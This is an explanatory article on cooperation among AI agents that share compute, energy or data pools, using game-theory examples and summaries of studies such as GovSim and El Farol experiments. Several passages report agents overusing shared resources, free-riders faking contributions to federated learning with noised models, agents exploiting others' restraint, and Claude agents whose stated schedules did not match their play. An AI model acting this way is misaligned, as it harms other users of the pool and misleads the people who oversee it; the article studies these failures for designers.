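# Cooperation among AI agents that share compute or data but have different objectives

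## Shared pools, and agents that want different things

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the outcome. Agents need computing power and data, which they usually share with other agents. A stock of compute, data or money that several agents draw on or contribute to is a *shared pool*. What each agent gets from the pool depends on what the others do, and the others may have quite different aims. For example, one agent may try to finish its own user's job as fast as possible, while another considers the effect on everybody. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same problem among people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI agents too.

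### A rate-limited service and a jointly trained model

Most agents use a language model run by a provider. They send it requests through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another), and the provider caps how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) they may use per minute. OpenAI sets these limits for a whole organisation or project, not for each user, so all the agents that a company runs on one project share an allowance. Failed requests also count against the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps retrying can use up the shared allowance without getting any results. Ordinary subscribers share an allowance between tools on a smaller scale. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, OpenAI has merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and a heavy coding job now leaves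 less for chat.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which eleven coding agents were started at once on a single API key. Three failed because of dropped connections and server errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the service had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. There was no conflict of interest, because the agents had one owner who would gladly have let any of them wait, and the natural remedy is a scheduler that makes them queue.

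Cooperation gets harder when the agents have different owners. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical rate-limited API shared by many assistants, each working for a different user. An assistant can consume aggressively for its user or hold back to keep the service available. If too many consume aggressively, throttling slows the service for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on norms, and they decide too quickly and too often for their users to approve each choice. An assistant that waits five seconds therefore helps strangers who may not do the same in return.

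The other standard case is a pool of data. In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model together, but each keeps its own records and shares only updates to the model. In this literature the "agent" is the organisation, or whatever software decides on its behalf how much to contribute. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives the example of hospitals with different patient populations that pool imaging data to detect rare conditions sooner. To supply each update, a hospital has to use compute and bandwidth, prepare the data and accept some risk to privacy. Every member gets the finished model regardless of how much it contributed, so a hospital that has already reached the accuracy it needs has a reason to contribute less.

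### Public goods, common-pool resources and free-riders

Members of these two pools are tempted to take too much from the API and to give too little to the model. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) distinguishes goods by two attributes, each ranging from low to high: how far one person's use leaves less for others, and how hard it is to keep people from benefiting.

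It is hard to exclude anyone from a *public good*, and one member's use of it takes little or nothing from the rest. Ostrom's examples include weather forecasts and knowledge, and the jointly trained model is also a public good as long as every member receives it. A *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is equally hard to exclude anyone from, but what one user takes is no longer available to the others. The API allowance is a common-pool resource because a token that one assistant uses is unavailable to the others for the rest of that minute. However, a provider can revoke a key far more easily than a village can close a lake, so exclusion is often difficult only among agents that already have access.

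A *free-rider* benefits from a pool without contributing to it or without limiting its own use. In a common-pool resource, free-riding need not look like misconduct. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a team of agents with a fixed pool of API credits that resets each day. Each agent does its job by calling the service whenever a call would advance its task, and none has a reason to save credits. The credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

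Free-riders on a data pool can hide the fact that they contribute nothing. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists some of the methods, such as sending back the same model they received, or adding a little noise first so that the result resembles honest work. Training usually still converges, but the shared model is worse, and the honest members have done work that benefits someone who did none.

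### Five agents with ten GPU-hours each

In a simple example, five agents each have 10 GPU-hours (a GPU is a type of chip used to train and run AI models). An agent can keep its hours for its own work or put them into a pool that benefits all five, perhaps by improving a model they all use. Each hour in the pool is worth 0.5 hours to every agent, including the contributor.

That figure of 0.5 is the *marginal return*, m, which is the amount each agent gains when one unit goes into the pool. An hour put in is worth 2.5 hours to the group, but only half an hour of that comes back to the agent that gave it, which creates the dilemma. If m were above 1, every agent would contribute out of self-interest, and if m times the number of agents were below 1, the pool would waste hours and nobody should contribute.

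If all five contribute everything, the pool holds 50 hours and each agent ends with 25. If one agent keeps its 10 hours while the other four contribute, the pool holds 40. The free-rider collects 20 from it on top of its own 10 and ends with 30, and the four contributors end with 20 each. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

| Agents that contribute all 10 hours | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Total for the five | Lowest payoff |
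|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 95 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | – | 125 | 25 |

An agent ends with 5 more hours if it keeps its ten than if it gives them away, whatever the other four do. An *equilibrium* (game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by its own objective by changing only its own choice. If all five agents care only about their own hours, the only equilibrium is an empty pool and 10 hours each. All five would prefer the outcome in the bottom row of the table, but no agent can bring it about alone, and one that contributes alone drops from 10 hours to 5.

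The example simplifies a good deal by assuming that agents choose only once, that they know the payoffs, and that one agent's hour is worth as much as another's. The last assumption fails for data pools. Procaccia and colleagues base their whole analysis on the fact that a record's value to a hospital depends on who supplied it. Still, an example with five agents and one number is enough to show the effect of different objectives.

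### Own payoff, total welfare and the worst-off

An agent's *objective* is whatever its choices tend to increase. The word doesn't imply feelings or an inner life. The phrase "by its own objective" is important in the definition of equilibrium because the choices that make sense depend on who is playing, even though the table does not.

A *self-interested agent* maximises only its own payoff. It keeps its ten hours in every row. The hospitals in the model of Procaccia and colleagues are self-interested because each wants to reach its own accuracy target with the least burden to itself, regardless of the burden on the others.

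An agent with a *total-welfare objective* gives weight to the sum of everyone's payoffs. If it cares only about that sum, it contributes even when nobody else does, because contributing raises the total from 50 to 65 hours. It ends up with 5 hours while the four free-riders have 15 each, but the unequal split doesn't matter to it because the sum is the same however the hours are divided.

A *worst-off objective*, also called maximin, gives weight to the lowest payoff in the group. Suppose an agent cares only about the lowest payoff. If nobody else contributes, it keeps its hours, because giving them away would reduce the lowest payoff from 10 to 5 (its own). Once another agent has contributed, that agent has the lowest payoff, and joining it raises the lowest payoff from 5 to 10. The worst-off objective therefore favours contributing unless nobody else has contributed. A designer who labels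 both objectives "prosocial" will miss this difference, and the pool may stay empty as a result.

Federated learning involves the same choice. Some training methods lower the shared model's average error across all members, which is close to a total-welfare objective. Others give extra weight to members for whom the model performs poorly.

Real agents may also mix these aims, putting some weight on their own payoff and some on the rest. And many people, and perhaps many agents, are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute or hold back only as far as others do. More than one objective can produce this behaviour. The worst-off agent just described comes close to it, and a self-interested agent can too, if it expects to meet the same partners again and to lose by cheating them. But matching what others do can also do harm. Reid and colleagues point out that agents which see others over-using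 a resource may draw on it harder themselves, which is rational for each agent but depletes the resource faster.

### Where an agent's objective comes from

Some differences in agents' objectives come from training. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it intends for them. The document uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. When Claude negotiates for one person against another, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command that runs from the company through developers to users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

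So neither company asks its models to maximise the total payoff of a pool they share. On Anthropic's account, the other users of a crowded API seem to be third parties, whose interests carry some weight. The model presumably has to judge how much to limit its own requests for their sake.

Developers can also train for an objective much more directly by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a modest set of examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a simple method in which developers write an imaginary agent's preferences as an economic formula, compute what that agent would choose in a two-player dilemma, and fine-tune a language model on those choices. One formula produces a purely selfish agent, and another produces a morally motivated one.

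Instructions are an easier way to set an agent's objective, and any user can give them. Willis and colleagues assume that people will steer their assistants with a general attitude, such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic", and leave the model to work out what that means in practice. Two copies of one model can therefore share a pool while pursuing opposite objectives. Even without such an instruction, an agent's objective depends largely on whom it acts for. An agent that buys compute for one firm will tend to treat the firm's gain as its own payoff, however considerate the underlying model may be.

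None of these routes is exact. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a principal asks for and what the agent does at run time. An agent may overlook the upkeep of the pool if its task does not include it. Even if the task does, the agent may weigh present use against future supply differently from how its principal intended. Anthropic and OpenAI concede that their models do not always behave as their documents describe. An agent's prompt shows what somebody told it to do, which is useful evidence about its objective but well short of a measurement.

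### What the designer of a pool has to decide

The *composition* of a group is the number of agents it contains of each objective or model. If the five-agent pool has two total-welfare agents and three self-interested ones, the two contribute and the three do not. This is an equilibrium, because no agent has a reason to change. The total is 80 hours out of a possible 125. Each contributor ends with 10 hours, the same as with no pool, while each free-rider has 20. The contributors may accept this, but their principals, who see their agents get half as much as the others, may well rewrite the instructions, which would change the composition.

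Anyone who sets up or judges a pool needs to know whether its particular mix of agents will sustain it and, if not, what the designer can change. The designer usually has some options. They may be able to alter the payoffs, for instance by making contributions more valuable to the agents that make them, or to let the agents meet repeatedly and see one another's records. They may also be able to add a *mechanism*, a rule such as a quota, payment, sanction or contract that changes what an agent gains by free-riding. If some of the agents belong to the designer, the designer can also choose their objectives.

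Which of these options is available depends largely on who owns the agents. The owner of eleven coding agents can impose a queue on all of them in an afternoon. On a platform where several firms run agents, a firm that tells its own agents to show restraint may only leave more for the others. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem and that the platform's shared rules must enforce the limits. That is probably right for many mixed groups, but it cannot hold for every group. Five agents pursuing total welfare would fill the five-agent pool without any rule, while five self-interested agents would leave it empty.

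## Identifying the dilemma a pool creates

The example with five agents and fifty GPU-hours has the payoffs of a public good. A crowded server or a shared battery has different payoffs, and the same agents can sustain one pool and ruin another. A designer therefore has to know what kind of pool the agents share before asking what they care about. The designer can classify most pools by asking three questions.

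### Three questions to ask of a pool

*Does use by one agent reduce what the others get?* A designer can find out by doubling one agent's load and measuring whether the others slow down. The test should use the heaviest load the designer expects, because extra use slows the other agents when a server is at full load but not when it is at a tenth of its capacity.

*Does the stock carry over and regrow?* Idle server time is lost, but energy left in a battery can be used the next day. Some stocks carry over but don't regrow. The daily API credits that Reid and colleagues describe last until somebody spends them, and nothing replaces them before the reset.

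*Do the agents have to supply the shared resource?* A designer can test this by considering what would happen if every agent stopped contributing. A provider's server would still be available a month later, but a jointly trained model would go stale because the agents are its only source of new data.

| Form of pool | One agent's use leaves less for others | Carries over and regrows | Agents supply it | Usual failure |
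|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per period (server, API limit) | Yes | No | No | Overload in one period, idle capacity in another |
| Regrowing stock (fishery, energy reserve) | Yes | Yes | No, or only in part | Depletion that outlasts the overuse |
| Fixed budget (daily credits) | Yes | Carries over, but no regrowth before the reset | No | Agents spend it too early |
| Data pool | No | Carries over, and use does not shrink it | Yes | Too little data, or poor data |

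A system may contain several shared resources, and the questions apply to each one separately. When hospitals train a model together, the model is a public good. If they also run it on one shared machine, the machine is a common-pool resource, and a hospital that contributes data generously can still overload it with queries.

Even if the answer to the question about use is "yes", the pool creates a dilemma only if the agents together want more than it can supply. If five agents can each use at most 8 units and the server supplies 40, none of them needs to hold back.

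### A capacity limit in each period

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which five service agents share a server. The agents produce images, text, video, code and voice, and the server supplies 20 TFLOPS (trillions of calculations per second) in each round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 TFLOPS, so they can request up to 40 in total, twice the supply. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to a larger number X, the server multiplies each request by (20/X)².

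Because of the square, overload reduces the server's total output as well as rationing it. The server then delivers 400/X in total, so when all five agents request 8 and X is 40, it delivers only 10 TFLOPS, or 2 each. If they had all requested 4, each would have received 4.

Suppose all five agents request 4, and one then raises its request to 8. The total is now 24, and the server cuts every request by about 31%, so that agent receives 5.6 and the others 2.8 each. An agent that cares only about the compute it receives does best by requesting 8 whatever the others do. The only equilibrium among five such agents is therefore for all of them to request 8, and each then gets 2, half of what they would have received by all requesting 4. The dilemma is the same as in the pool of GPU-hours, except that here agents over-request instead of withholding.

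Huang and colleagues gave their agents a second goal, to avoid triggering the throttling rule. One prompt put the agent's own task quality first, another put avoiding throttling first, and a third stated both goals without ranking them. After each round the agents saw the allocations and the size of the cut. The server ran more efficiently under the second and third prompts than under the first, but no prompt got rid of throttling. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. The experiment is small, with three repetitions of five rounds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, even agents told to put avoiding throttling first overloaded the server, when an equal split of 4 each was available and easy to work out.

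### The El Farol problem

Some requests are all or nothing, so a job either runs in this period or waits. The standard model for this case is the El Farol Bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the economist Brian Arthur's 1994 version, everyone would like to go to the bar, but the evening is enjoyable only if the bar is not too full, and people decide independently. Takata and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, gave the problem to 20 language-model agents that could talk to one another, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's limit.

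*The Coordination Gap* (2026) classes El Farol as a congestion game, in which each player's payoff depends on how many others use the same resource. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have an equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise. In experiments on a similar game, where people decide whether to enter a market of limited size, total entry comes close to the efficient number even though individual choices are hard to predict.

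Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use a bar to represent compute, bandwidth or energy. In every round, each of N agents decides whether to request one unit from a system with capacity C. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and the total stays within C, or if it holds back and the total exceeds C. Otherwise it scores −1. With four agents and a capacity of two, two requests make an equilibrium that uses the capacity exactly. The two agents that hold back score −1, but either would still score −1 if it joined in, because its request would cause an overload. These agents need only a way to settle whose turn it is, such as a simple rota, whereas the agents on the throttled server need a rule that restrains them.

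Without a rota, each of the N agents can independently request a unit with probability C/N, so that expected demand equals the capacity C. With four agents and two units, that probability is one half. The system is overloaded when three or four agents request, which happens with probability 4/16 + 1/16, or 31.25%.

Language models did worse than coin flipping. In groups of four with a capacity of two, smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between small and large models is shaky because their 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness.

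Part of the gap comes from the payoff rule. An agent loses as much by holding back when there is room as by requesting when there isn't, so self-interested agents have reason to request more often than the coin does. If all four request with a probability of about 0.65, none of them gains by changing its own probability, and together they overload the system 57% of the time. The smaller models came close to that rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

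Personality made an even bigger difference. In groups of three with a capacity of one, where the coin overloads the system in 25.9% of rounds, agents prompted to be cautious overloaded it in 25%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Mori and Johnson argue that models overload a resource because they reason alike and so make the same choices. However, by their own measure, there was little correlation between the agents' choices in these groups, which suggests that most of them requested too often. Caution can also leave agents without access. Across all the runs, about a quarter of the agents rarely made a request, and their longest spells without access averaged 73.5 rounds, a problem that an operator watching only for overloads would have missed.

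A companion study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), varied how scarce the resource was. Seven language models, small enough that they might run on a phone or in a car, competed for between one and six units over 500 rounds. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent figures, and a short program turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication, from agents that tossed a coin to different models that learned from their results and formed groups.

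When capacity was below about half the number of agents, agents that decided by coin toss overloaded the system least, and diversity and learning made overload more frequent. When capacity was above about 60% of that number, diverse populations that learned almost eliminated overload. In Johnson's example of seven electric cars, the cars should run identical, simple software if there are two charging points, but different models that learn if there are five.

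The threshold is useful because a designer can calculate C/N before buying any agents. The advice about simple software needs more caution, because Johnson set the coins to C/N in advance. This gave the simple population the right request rate, while the other agents never learned the capacity. The study also reports that some agents "won" 84% of rounds when only one unit was available. But the system was overloaded in 91.5% of those rounds, so nearly all those wins must have come from staying away, and these agents got very little of the resource.

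### A lake whose fish double every month

Overusing a stock that regrows leaves less of it for later, whereas overcrowding a bar one Thursday does not make the bar smaller the next. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, the best-known test of language models on such a stock, which is built around three shared resources, including a lake.

Five agents fish the lake for up to twelve months. It holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock is gone for good. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so if S is the stock and H the total catch, next month's stock is the smaller of 100 and 2 × (S − H). A full lake can therefore supply 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent.

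Slight overfishing is enough to destroy the stock. If each agent takes 12 tonnes a month instead of 10, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80, then to 40, and the agents catch the last fish in the third month. Together they land 160 tonnes, compared with 600 over the year if each had taken 10 tonnes a month.

Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 did far worse than that. Several emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units when 120 were possible. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going to the end in 53.3% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the stock later. Even a selfish agent has reason to spare some fish if the others do the same, so this is a failure of foresight more than of goodwill. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo,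 Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the gap between large and small models and extended the test to groups that mix models.

Newer models handle the lake better, but not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, mostly small or mid-sized, in a version where each agent needs 7 units a round to survive. Five agents need 35, and the full lake can supply 50. When the agents could talk but not make binding rules, 21 of 40 groups completed twelve rounds without any agent starving.

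The average combines runs that failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all five, and its lake lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 also failed in all five, but because its agents caught too little. They never overfished and the lake stayed healthy, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end. A designer who measured only the state of the lake would have counted Mistral's runs as successes.

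Rehm then let the lake shrink. When its sustainable yield fell to 32.5, just under the 35 that the agents needed, two of the 40 groups survived intact, and none did when it fell to 28. Even GPT-5.4 Mini went from five successes to none in both cases. At 28, the catch alone could not feed five agents, so they would have needed savings from the early rounds or a smaller group.

Models also struggle when they cannot talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim on a model from the Qwen3.5 family, with no communication between agents. Agents that took the most useful next step kept the resource alive for an average of 26.5% of the twelve rounds. Other agents followed a reasoning template that made them ask two things before acting: whether their share of the work was already settled, and whether what one agent takes is lost to the rest. They kept the resource alive for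 85.2% of the rounds, or 67.9% without the question about the resource. Classifying the pool therefore seems to help the agents as well as their designer.

All users have the same standing in these lakes. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to fish, which is seldom true when one firm owns the platform and others rent space on it.

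### Logistic regrowth and the ratio of demand to yield

Doubling up to a limit is a crude model of regrowth. Fisheries science usually assumes *logistic growth*, in which a stock S with capacity K regrows in each round by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where r is the regrowth rate. A nearly empty stock regrows slowly because there is little left to grow from, and a nearly full one because there is little room. Regrowth peaks when the stock is at half its capacity, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the most that users can take in every round without running the stock down. Dividing the users' total demand by it gives the *demand-to-yield ratio*, ρ (the Greek letter rho). If ρ is above 1, no level of the stock can meet the demand for long.

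*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Four agents each need 2.75 kWh a round from it, or 11 kWh in total. With a regrowth rate of 0.611, the reserve can supply at most 0.611 × 60/4 = 9.17 kWh a round, so ρ is 11/9.17 = 1.2.

The reserve starts half full, at 30 kWh. If the agents drew 11 kWh every round and contributed nothing, and the battery did not wear, the stock would fall by less than 2 kWh in the first round. It would then fall faster each round, because below the halfway mark a smaller stock regrows less. It would hold about 20 kWh after five rounds and about 2 kWh after nine, and in the tenth it could not meet demand. The early decline is so small that an operator could easily mistake it for noise.

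A ratio below 1 does not guarantee that the reserve will last, either. With a regrowth rate of 0.917, peak regrowth is 13.75 kWh and ρ is 0.8. A steady demand of 11 kWh then balances regrowth when the reserve is at about 43 kWh or about 17 kWh. If the reserve starts above 17 kWh, it moves towards 43 kWh and stays there, but if it starts below 17 kWh, the same demand empties it. A designer therefore needs to know the current level of the reserve as well as the ratio.

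Few compute pools regrow as the logistic model describes. Many rate limiters refill an allowance at a constant speed up to a cap, so an allowance that agents have used up recovers as fast as one they have barely touched. Agents that overuse it have to wait, but they don't shrink the future supply. The logistic model suits pools that heavy use damages, such as batteries that wear out when users drain them too far.

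### An energy reserve that the agents could have kept

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used their reserve to find out where depletion begins. Each agent in the study runs a site that has surplus electricity by day and a shortage at night. It can store the surplus in its own battery, add some to the reserve, switch off part of its demand, or draw on the reserve. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own electricity service going for as long as possible. They mentioned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's future capacity, but did not ask for cooperation. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

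Each run had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) and lasted 24 rounds, a number the agents did not know. The main comparison changed only the regrowth rate, with ten runs for each model at each setting. The outcome measure was the *reserve gap*, the average share by which the reserve fell short of its half-full level:

| Demand-to-yield ratio | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
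|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents maintained the reserve as long as regrowth could cover their demand, and ran it down once regrowth fell short. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was almost empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The agents bore the cost themselves because they had to buy electricity from the grid as a fallback, and they bought over 93% of it in the second half of the run.

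The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve even with a ratio above 1, by switching off some demand or contributing more of their surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this by computing what a single planner would do on behalf of all four agents, and the planner kept the reserve at least half full throughout. They then computed what four self-interested agents would do if each planned ahead. When these agents valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, they too preserved the reserve. At 90%, they drained it about as badly as the language models had. Self-interest therefore explains the depletion only when combined with too little weight on the future, or with behaviour that amounts to the same thing.

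The study doesn't show whether the models were impatient, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap at a ratio of 1.2 from 0.455 to 0.102 but barely changed the other two models' gaps. Faster regrowth didn't help when demand rose with it. In a further test, the reserve recovered almost as quickly as in the abundant case, but higher demand brought the ratio back to 1.2, and all three models depleted the reserve even further. A designer should therefore watch demand relative to regrowth, rather than regrowth alone.

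### Data pools, where use is free and supply is costly

A data pool has the opposite problem. Its members have to take on the burden of supplying the data, but nobody has to ration the jointly trained model.

For shared data, the marginal return m serves the same purpose as C/N and ρ do for compute. It is harder to apply here than in the pool of GPU-hours because records differ in value from member to member, so each member has a different m.

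Neglect of a data pool is also harder to detect than overuse of a server. Everyone notices when a server becomes slow, but a neglected data pool merely yields a model that is less accurate than it could have been, and the members have no better model to compare it with.

### What others can do with an agent's restraint

Suppose the five agents on the 20-TFLOPS server each request 4 TFLOPS, and one of them cuts its request to 2 to help the group. A greedier agent can then raise its request to 6 without triggering throttling, because the total is still 20. The first agent has given up 2 TFLOPS to the second, and the server has no more headroom than before.

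When an agent holds back from using a common-pool resource, others can use up whatever it leaves, but they cannot use up a contribution to a public good. When one of the five agents in the earlier example put its 10 GPU-hours into the pool, each of the others gained 5 hours, and none of them could take the 10 hours out again. They could respond by contributing less themselves, but the pool would still hold at least the first agent's 10 hours.

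In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a sustainable pattern of fishing for three months, then added a newcomer prompted to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 34.8. The newcomer's large first catches took fish that the other four had left to regrow the stock. Some groups recovered. In one run, the newcomer reduced its catch after the others talked to it.

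Restraint is also fragile because agents can anticipate that others will abandon it. Yuan and colleagues tried several methods in which each agent predicts what the others will do and then chooses its best response. Such predictions often help agents divide up tasks, but in GovSim, expecting others to harvest gave agents a reason to harvest first. With every method, the resource lasted fewer than six of the twelve rounds on average.

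What an agent adds to a pool or leaves unused is safe only if other agents cannot withdraw it. In the energy reserve, any agent can draw at night a kilowatt-hour that another added by day, and a shared budget works the same way. An agent that cares about the group can therefore improve a data pool on its own, but in a compute pool its effort may only benefit the least considerate user, unless a cap on each agent's use protects what it leaves.

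## Measuring what each agent cares about

Other agents can exploit restraint, so the designer needs to know which agents will hold back and why. An agent's choices are better evidence of this than its prompt or what it says about its values. But choices in a working pool are hard to interpret. An agent that requests little compute may care about the other users, expect them to retaliate, or have misread the rules. One that requests a lot may be selfish or may not look beyond the current round. Experimental economists have designed choice tasks that rule out some of these explanations, and researchers now give similar tasks to language models.

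### Choosing between ready-made splits

In the simplest test, an agent picks one of several ready-made splits between itself and another agent. The other agent has no say, so the choice cannot depend on what the first agent expects it to do. Suppose the splits are in GPU-hours:

| Option | Deciding agent | Other agent | Total | Lowest payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
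| B | 5 | 18 | 23 | 5 | 13 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 19 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

A self-interested agent picks A. An agent that maximizes total welfare picks B, although B gives it fewer hours than any other option. An agent that prioritizes whoever is worst off picks C, where nobody gets less than 7 hours. An *inequity-averse* agent dislikes having less than others (envy) or more (guilt). If it subtracts half of any gap from its own hours, A is worth 5 to it, B −1.5, C 4.5 and D 6, so it picks D.

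A single choice shows which aim the agent put first, but not how much it would give up for that aim. To measure this, the tester varies how much the agent loses relative to what the other agent gains. An agent might accept losing 1 hour if the other gains 5 but refuse if the other gains only 2. The point at which it switches measures the weight it puts on the other's payoff.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) ran a related test on four models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model had to find the fairest way to divide a few items, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. The model usually had no stake in the outcome. Each model answered ten such problems 100 times, and Hosseini and Khanna compared the answers with those people gave in a 2007 experiment.

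People's most common type of answer was a perfectly equal division with no other merit. The models preferred efficient divisions, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, and *envy-free* ones, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. They gave lower priority to helping the worst-off person. Each model's five most common types of answer included the division that was best for that person only when it was also envy-free. Such answers made up 17.8% of GPT-4o's total, 7.7% of Claude's, 7.2% of Llama's and 5.7% of Gemini's.

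The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In one problem, 32.6% of people proposed the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time, but Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it from any menu. The models' explanations suggest that they seldom proposed equal shares because they tended to hand out items one by one to whoever valued them most. A model's own proposal therefore reflects how it calculates as well as its aims. A menu tests aims more cleanly, but open-ended proposals may better predict what agents will do in a pool where they have to work out their own requests.

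### Asking for a contribution at every level

The second method measures how an agent responds to others. In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr used the *strategy method* in a public goods experiment. Each participant first chose a fixed contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute according to their table, so participants had a financial reason to fill it in honestly.

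With the table, an agent doesn't have to guess what the others will give. In ordinary play, an agent that gives nothing may be selfish, or it may be a conditional cooperator that expects the others to give nothing. In the table, a free-rider enters zero in every row, a total-welfare agent enters the maximum, and a conditional cooperator's entries rise with the others' average. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr classed about half of their participants as conditional cooperators and roughly 30% as free-riders. Another 14% had hump-shaped entries, which rose with the others' average up to a point and then fell.

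Some objectives look the same in such a table. In the pool where five agents have 10 GPU-hours each, suppose four contribute the same amount. If the fifth cares only about raising the lowest payoff, it matches them. If it gave less, the others would have the lowest payoffs, and it could raise those by giving more. If it gave more, its own payoff would be the lowest. An agent that cares only about closing the gap between payoffs also matches the others. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a menu such as the one above, where the agent that cares about the lowest payoff picks C and the agent that cares about the gap picks D.

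In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) adapted the table to withdrawals from a shared stock. They had 540 agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, play eight periods in groups of four and then fill in their schedules. When the payoffs had no lasting consequences for the agents, 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents were conditional. No agent in any version of the experiment was a free-rider.

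These figures, from November 2026, are weak evidence of goodwill, because the stock involved no real dilemma. Every agent received everything it asked for, and no agent's withdrawals affected another's payoff, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. In one version, an agent had to withdraw an average of 13.75 units a period to stay solvent. Between 22% and 32% of the agents went bankrupt by taking too little, and nobody benefited from their restraint. The agents seem to have responded to the story of a fragile commons rather than to the payoffs. The Claude agents' schedules also did not match their play. In the version without lasting consequences, they took 17.7 units more in the final period than in the middle of the game, but the schedules they filled in afterwards were cooperative.

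Other models play no differently when a game is about to end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a ten-round public goods game and found no drop in contributions, even when the prompt announced the last round. A schedule is therefore a useful first measurement, but the tester should check it against several rounds of actual play.

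### Fitting a preference weight and a noise term

Agents do not choose consistently. If a model contributes in a quarter of its trials, it may put a little weight on the others' payoffs, or it may be selfish but often make mistakes. A tester can separate these explanations by giving the model many games with different payoffs and estimating its preference and error rate together.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, assume that an agent values an outcome at

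V = own payoff + λ × total payoff,

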